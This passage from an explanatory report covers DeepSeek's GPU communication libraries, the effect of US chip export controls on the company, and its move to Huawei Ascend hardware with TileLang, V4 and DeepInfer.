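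However, an engineer who has learned how caches, networks and processors interfere with each other can use that knowledge on any chip, though the instructions will be new, and so can anyone who reads the published design. *DeepEP* lists an experimental version for AMD's GPUs, Mori-EP, which supports only the low-latency mode for generating text. It also lists UCCL-EP, a separate project that works with GPUs and network cards from several makers.

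Finn (2026) explains in *UCCL-EP* that DeepEP requires the GPU to control directly what the network card sends and when, which many combinations of GPU and card do not allow. UCCL-EP keeps DeepEP's communication pattern but replaces the transport. The GPU passes its request to a program on the CPU, which instructs the card. This adds a step, but the GPU and the card no longer need to communicate directly.

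Finn's difficulty shows that the software depends on more than the GPU. His company, Doubleword, has time on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer built with Nvidia chips. Its nodes communicate over Slingshot, an HPE network that does not let GPUs start transfers themselves. As of June 2026, neither DeepEP nor UCCL-EP ran on Isambard-AI.

DeepSeek itself has also ported DeepEP to Huawei's chips. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) that the components DeepSeek released for Huawei's Ascend platform in September 2026 included the library.

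### How the code moved into Nvidia's library

In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek released a second version of DeepEP, which moved its code for Nvidia's chips closer to Nvidia's standard software. Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2* covered the release, and BestHub, which republished the article, dates it to 23 April.

In the new version, DeepSeek replaced NVSHMEM with GPU-Initiated Networking (GIN), a part of NCCL. NCCL had traditionally used a CPU thread to operate the network card. In version 2.28, Nvidia added functions that let a kernel write to the memory of a GPU in another node, signal that the data has arrived, or wait for such a signal. Dispatch needs these basic operations, and DeepSeek previously had to get them from outside NCCL.

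DeepSeek says the new version also needs far fewer SMs for V3-style training, four to six instead of 24, with equal or better performance. On an H800, that would leave at least 126 SMs for the model's arithmetic instead of 108, an increase of 17%. In DeepSeek's tests with 32 Hopper GPUs, the new version used six SMs and reached 61 gigabytes per second in both dispatch and combine. The first version reached 58 in dispatch and 57 in combine, but with batches half the size.

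The second version is also less specialised. It calculates the number of SMs from the number of experts and the number each token uses, so developers no longer have to find good settings by trial. It supports groups of up to 2,048 GPUs, but its buffers use more memory. It still requires a GPU that supports Hopper's PTX, and it compiles its kernels with nvcc when a program runs. The switch that turns off the aggressive PTX now affects only the old kernels, which DeepSeek has kept for existing programs.

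Meanwhile, Nvidia was borrowing from DeepSeek. Goldman and colleagues built NCCL EP, a set of mixture-of-experts functions that runs on NCCL. They derived its low-latency kernels from DeepEP and cut the memory these need to about a tenth. The kernels for large batches, such as those in training, come from another library, Hybrid-EP. In tests on up to eight nodes of H100s, the low-latency kernels performed competitively with DeepEP's. The engineers' main argument for NCCL EP is that it is more convenient than DeepEP, which companies had to maintain as a second communication system alongside NCCL and which lacked NCCL's ability to detect a cluster's wiring or recover from faults. Developers can now call `ncclEpDispatch` and `ncclEpCombine` instead.

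## 2025 to 2026: export controls and DeepSeek's move towards Huawei chips

By 2026 DeepSeek had brought its Nvidia code closer to Nvidia's own communication library. But it could not count on buying enough Nvidia chips, and it was preparing to run its models on Huawei's. Analysts had debated since V3's release whether US export controls were holding the company back.

### Software against a shortage of chips

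The best support for the view that software had made the controls ineffective came from DeepSeek's engineers. Zhao and colleagues, who include the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, present V3 as evidence that designing a model and its software around the hardware can make training cheap, "leveling the playing field for smaller teams". They do not judge US policy. Dylan Patel came closer to doing so on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2025, when he said that the US had limited the H800's interconnect and DeepSeek had found ways to use the GPU fully anyway.

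Nathan Lambert, on the same podcast, thought this missed what the controls could do. He saw few scenarios in which China could not train AI models, since two thousand GPUs are not hard to get. Getting 100,000 to serve a product like ChatGPT is much harder, so he thought strong controls would greatly reduce how much people in China could use AI. Patel agreed that training takes only a fraction of a company's chips. He said Meta had bought more than 400,000 GPUs and trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of them. Reasoning models take even more chips to serve, because they do far more computation for each answer. Lambert cited OpenAI's o3, which had cost between $5 and $20 per question on a test of abstract puzzles.

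Patel's view of the controls depended on how soon AI would change society. If the change is slow, he said, the controls guarantee that China wins in the long run. Lambert explained that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC lose Chinese customers, while China invests heavily in its own chips and eventually sells them abroad. If large changes come within five or ten years, Patel thought, limiting China's computing power is the only way for the US to gain a sizeable advantage. He expected the changes to come soon.

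The limit on NVLink bandwidth did not stop V3, since InfiniBand was the slower link in DeepSeek's design. But the software that made this possible also helps companies with better chips, as Nvidia's tests on H100s showed. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, planned to add DeepEP's second version. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so its American competitors can apply them to many more GPUs.

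### What DeepSeek could not build

DeepSeek designed V3's network for eight times as many GPUs as the 2,048 it used. Zhao and colleagues say that policy limited the number, but they do not name the policy. The timing suggests the US rule of October 2023, which blocked sales of the H800 to China, because Patel said that DeepSeek bought these GPUs late that year.

With perfect scaling, eight times as many GPUs could have cut the main stage of V3's training from 54 days to about a week, or trained a model with eight times the computation in the same 54 days. Meta had a cluster of roughly that size for Llama 3.

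DeepSeek had more than the 2,048 GPUs. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated the total at closer to 50,000, which DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s by 2021, before the controls began. The shared GPUs were also needed for trading, research and DeepSeek's online service. Lambert estimated that developers of a notable new model use two to four times as much computation for experiments as for the final training run.

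Some of the hardware DeepSeek lacked would have been hard to replace with any amount of programming. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each GPU sends 32 tokens at a time to nine experts each, at three bytes per number for dispatch and combine together:

3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

Each layer takes twice that, because two batches alternate between communication and calculation, and the model has 61 layers. They then repeated the sum for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs by NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second each way:

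| | InfiniBand | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per GPU | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Communication per layer, one batch | 121 µs | 6.7 µs |
| Time per generated token | 14.8 ms | 0.82 ms |
| Tokens per second for one user | 67 | about 1,200 |

These figures are upper limits, and DeepSeek had not tested those in the second column. In SemiAnalysis's 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4, the GB200 system performed up to five times better than a smaller system with B200 chips. That is well short of eighteen times, but still a large advantage from connecting more GPUs over NVLink.

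### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia reduced the processing speed of its next chip for China, the H20, but left the connections between chips unchanged, the opposite of what it had done with the H800. Patel noted that the H20 had more and faster memory than the H100, an advantage that helps more with generating text than with training.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a faster version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25%. The newer Blackwell chips could still not be sold there. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule replacing automatic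 refusal with case-by-case review for chips of the H200's class.

The same month, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. He said that Nvidia's records showed its staff had helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently, and that China's military later used DeepSeek's models. He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave this help. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that the military had no reason to depend on American technology.

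Chip companies normally give this kind of technical help. Nvidia also continued to give it publicly, and Shan and colleagues thank its engineers for supporting their tests of V4 from the day of its release. If Moolenaar's account is right, though, DeepSeek had help making V3 efficient, which weakens the claim that it overcame the export controls through its own ingenuity.

The new licensing policy did not end the shortage. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues wrote that the US was still heavily restricting shipments to China. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They also mentioned pressure from inside China to build a fully domestic system, so US rules are not the only reason for the move to Huawei.

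### Liang's account to investors

Liang described the shortage at a meeting with investors in 2026, while DeepSeek was raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). A record of the meeting leaked in July. 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* contains 118 remarks from the nearly four-hour session, and Jiemian News (2026) published a shorter selection in *DeepSeek融资会议实录*.

In Jiemian's version, Liang said that DeepSeek believed in making models larger and that only a lack of computing power prevented it. He said Chinese companies were nowhere near the limits of scale discussed in Silicon Valley. He thought the shortage also meant that researchers learned less, because they could run fewer experiments. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports his estimate that China was six to 18 months behind. According to *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達* (TechNews, 2026), he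 said that DeepSeek's computing power could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters. He presumably meant the parameters used for each token, since V3 already had 671 billion in total and used 37 billion per token.

Liang was asking investors for money, which gave him a reason to present DeepSeek's main problem as one that money could help solve. He also partly blamed China's own industry for spreading its chips over too many companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after posts about his leaked remarks went viral.

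He also said that DeepSeek priced its service to earn back the cost of new equipment in ten months, and that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would face costs several times higher because they lacked DeepSeek's software optimisations. If he is right, the software lets DeepSeek serve many more people with each chip, but the company still needs more chips to train larger models.

### One source for several chips

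DeepSeek's move to other chips relies on TileLang, a language for writing kernels. A PTX instruction tells one thread what to do with particular registers. In TileLang, programmers work with tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix. The central loop of a matrix multiplication looks like this:

```
for k in T.Pipelined(T.ceildiv(K, block_K), num_stages=3):
    T.copy(A[by * block_M, k * block_K], A_shared)
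    T.copy(B[k * block_K, bx * block_N], B_shared)
    T.gemm(A_shared, B_shared, C_local)
```

The two `copy` lines bring a tile of each matrix into fast memory, and `gemm` multiplies them and adds the product to a running total. `num_stages=3` lets the chip fetch later tiles while it multiplies the current ones. The loop doesn't specify threads, registers or machine instructions, because the compiler chooses those for each kind of chip. For an Nvidia GPU, the compiler normally produces CUDA C++, so the finished kernel depends on the CUDA platform even though the source code doesn't.

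Programmers who want the best speed must still adapt their code to the chip. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has separate "cube" cores for multiplying matrices and "vector" cores for most other arithmetic, whereas each of the H800's 132 SMs does both. Shan and Patel tested a version with 28 cube cores. They ran a small program that reads memory, increasing the number of blocks, and the time per read rose from 134 nanoseconds with 18 blocks to 182 with 56. With 64 blocks it jumped to 391, which suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores and the extra blocks had to wait for others to finish. A kernel that divides its work to suit 132 SMs could waste much of such a chip.

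### The Ascend releases

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and five of its own projects. The five include DeepEP, the matrix-multiplication library DeepGEMM, the attention library FlashMLA and a collection called TileKernels. DeepSeek put the Ascend versions of DeepEP and DeepGEMM in separate repositories, so porting them probably took more than recompiling existing code.

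Uko (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* that these tools build on CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips. CANN is the equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA platform. Huawei began releasing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract developers. When Huawei ran a smaller version of V4 on 16 Ascend chips, it used CANN's functions for dispatch and combine, each of which merges communication and calculation in one kernel. DeepSeek has therefore gained a second supplier, but its code for Huawei's chips depends on Huawei's platform.

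The Ascend 950 suits DeepSeek better than the H800 did in one respect, because it has the kind of separate communication processor that DeepSeek had asked chipmakers for. Shan and colleagues describe an engine that can read data from another chip, add it up and store the result, as combine requires, without using the cores that do the model's arithmetic.

DeepSeek went further in December with DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period:

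| Measure | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Average length of a request | about 98,000 tokens |
| Median wait for the first token of an answer | 277 milliseconds |
| Speed of each answer | about 138 tokens per second |

The wait is short in large part because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input tokens in earlier requests and could reuse the cached results. The figures show that Ascend chips can run a large commercial service at a good speed. They cannot be used to compare Ascend with Nvidia, because DeepSeek did not publish the number of chips it used or the same measurements for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which DeepInfer also supports.

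### Running a model and training one

DeepSeek's published results on Ascend are for running finished models. A company can serve a model from many small, independent groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass and much more memory. A chip that serves V4 well may still be a poor choice for training its successor.

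Huawei does sell a version of the Ascend 950 for training, the 950DT, with faster memory than the 950PR. Manufacturing is another problem. Shan and Patel report that only some of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so the company sorts both into several grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. In early 2025 Patel had traced Huawei's difficulties to the US decision to cut it off from TSMC's advanced production, which he said set the company back several years.

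Forecasts differ on when DeepSeek will switch to Huawei. TechNews reported that Liang said Huawei could make Nvidia unnecessary within a year. Shan and Patel expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software in 2028, or possibly 2027. Their date seems more realistic, since they had tested the hardware and were not raising money for DeepSeek, but it is also uncertain because DeepSeek has yet to show a major training run on Ascend.

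### V4's launch and the "CUDA moat"

Investors often speak of a "CUDA moat", meaning that customers stay with Nvidia because so much software works only on its chips. Liang told investors that the moat was quickly disappearing. He said this was partly because AI can now write code, which makes rival software much easier to build.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Shan and colleagues tested the largest version, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on several makers' chips from the first day. It ran well on Nvidia's chips in both vLLM and SGLang, another open-source program for serving models. Huawei also had a working, optimised version immediately, whereas only Nvidia's software had been ready when V3 and R1 came out. On AMD's MI355X, each user received one or two tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

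AMD's engineers made the model more than 100 times faster in 26 days. Most of the gain came from replacing general-purpose PyTorch code with kernels written for the chip. Some of these were in TileLang, including one for attention that the engineers later replaced with a Triton version. By then the MI355X could outperform Nvidia's H200 in some settings, though AMD's software still could not run V4 across several nodes.

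Nvidia's own program for serving models, TensorRT-LLM, also failed at first. It treated each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, but the largest V4 uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch without correcting the size, so for over a week the program produced nonsense under its default settings. SemiAnalysis wrote the fix. Nvidia's advantage on launch day therefore came largely from open-source projects whose developers support its chips first.

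Patel has a different explanation for why customers stay with Nvidia. In Sequoia's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a 2026 interview, he accepted that AI-written code had weakened the moat, but argued that what people call the CUDA moat has little to do with CUDA. He said companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba design their open models around Nvidia's GPUs, down to the size of each expert, so anyone who downloads one gets the best results on those GPUs. He called Google's TPUs excellent chips, but said they run DeepSeek's models badly.

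AMD's month of catching up fits the older explanation better, because its engineers achieved the hundredfold gain without changing V4's design. Most of the initial problem was therefore missing software. Patel's argument may explain more of the differences that remain once every chip has good kernels. He said that DeepSeek had shaped V3's experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and V4's for both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's chips. If he is right, companies that download V4 have less reason to prefer Nvidia than those that downloaded V3.
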